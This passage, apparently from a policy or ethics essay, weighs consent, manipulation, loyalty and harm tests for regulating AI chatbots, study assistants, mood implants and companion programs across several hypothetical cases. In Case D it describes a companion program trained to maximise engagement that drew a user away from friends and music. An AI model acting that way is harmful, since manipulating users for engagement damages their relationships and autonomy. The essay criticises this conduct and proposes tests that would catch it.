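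The alternatives also rely on some idea of what is normal. A consent test needs a standard for when someone's mind is working well enough to decide, and the patient in Case C might not meet it while in deep despair or extreme elation. A manipulation test assumes some view of how people reason when nobody interferes. Tests for harm and bounded influence need a comparison, such as a random feed or a human tutor. But these standards are narrower than a standard of health. They describe how people make decisions or what would happen without the product, so officials don't have to say which moods and wishes are healthy.

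### Combining the tests

A combined rule could use each test where it works best. The tests of consent, manipulation and loyalty would set limits on what AI systems may do to anyone. The amount of testing a system needs would depend on evidence of harm, with lighter checks if its effects are easy to reverse. Diagnosis would help determine who gets publicly funded care and how much risk is acceptable.

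In Case A, both users could talk to the chatbot, with the same protection from manipulation and the same help in a crisis. An insurer would pay for a clinically tested version only for the user with depression. In Case B, both students could use the assistant at home if it didn't weaken their reading. The student with ADHD could also have funded support and reminders in the exam room.

Case C is harder because, if diagnosis decides how much risk is acceptable, the treatment-enhancement line can again determine what is permitted. To avoid this, officials should use the severity of the illness as evidence of likely benefit, and not treat the diagnosis itself as permission. Once the patient has the implant and has reached an ordinary mood, the clinic would need good evidence before trying to raise it further. It should ask for consent while the patient's mood is ordinary, increase the stimulation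 in small steps and agree in advance when to reduce it.

A diagnosis also shouldn't excuse manipulating a patient who can make their own decisions. A person with depression may accept a risky treatment, but that doesn't justify a clinic tricking them into it. A patient who can't decide would need a representative and a separate rule requiring the clinic to show that no gentler method would work.

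In Case D, diagnosis matters only if the user loses control over their use of the companion program. The company would have to ask users which changes they would welcome, avoid training the program to maximise the time they spend with it, and compare its users with similar people who don't use it. Kanwal and Tran argue that requirements should increase with a system's influence, so a company whose program talks to people every day for a year should do much more to meet them than one that makes a recipe app. If the second user had asked for encouragement to go out more, their program could pass. The program that drew the first user away from friends and the cello would fail if the company had trained it to keep people talking, however content the user was at the end.
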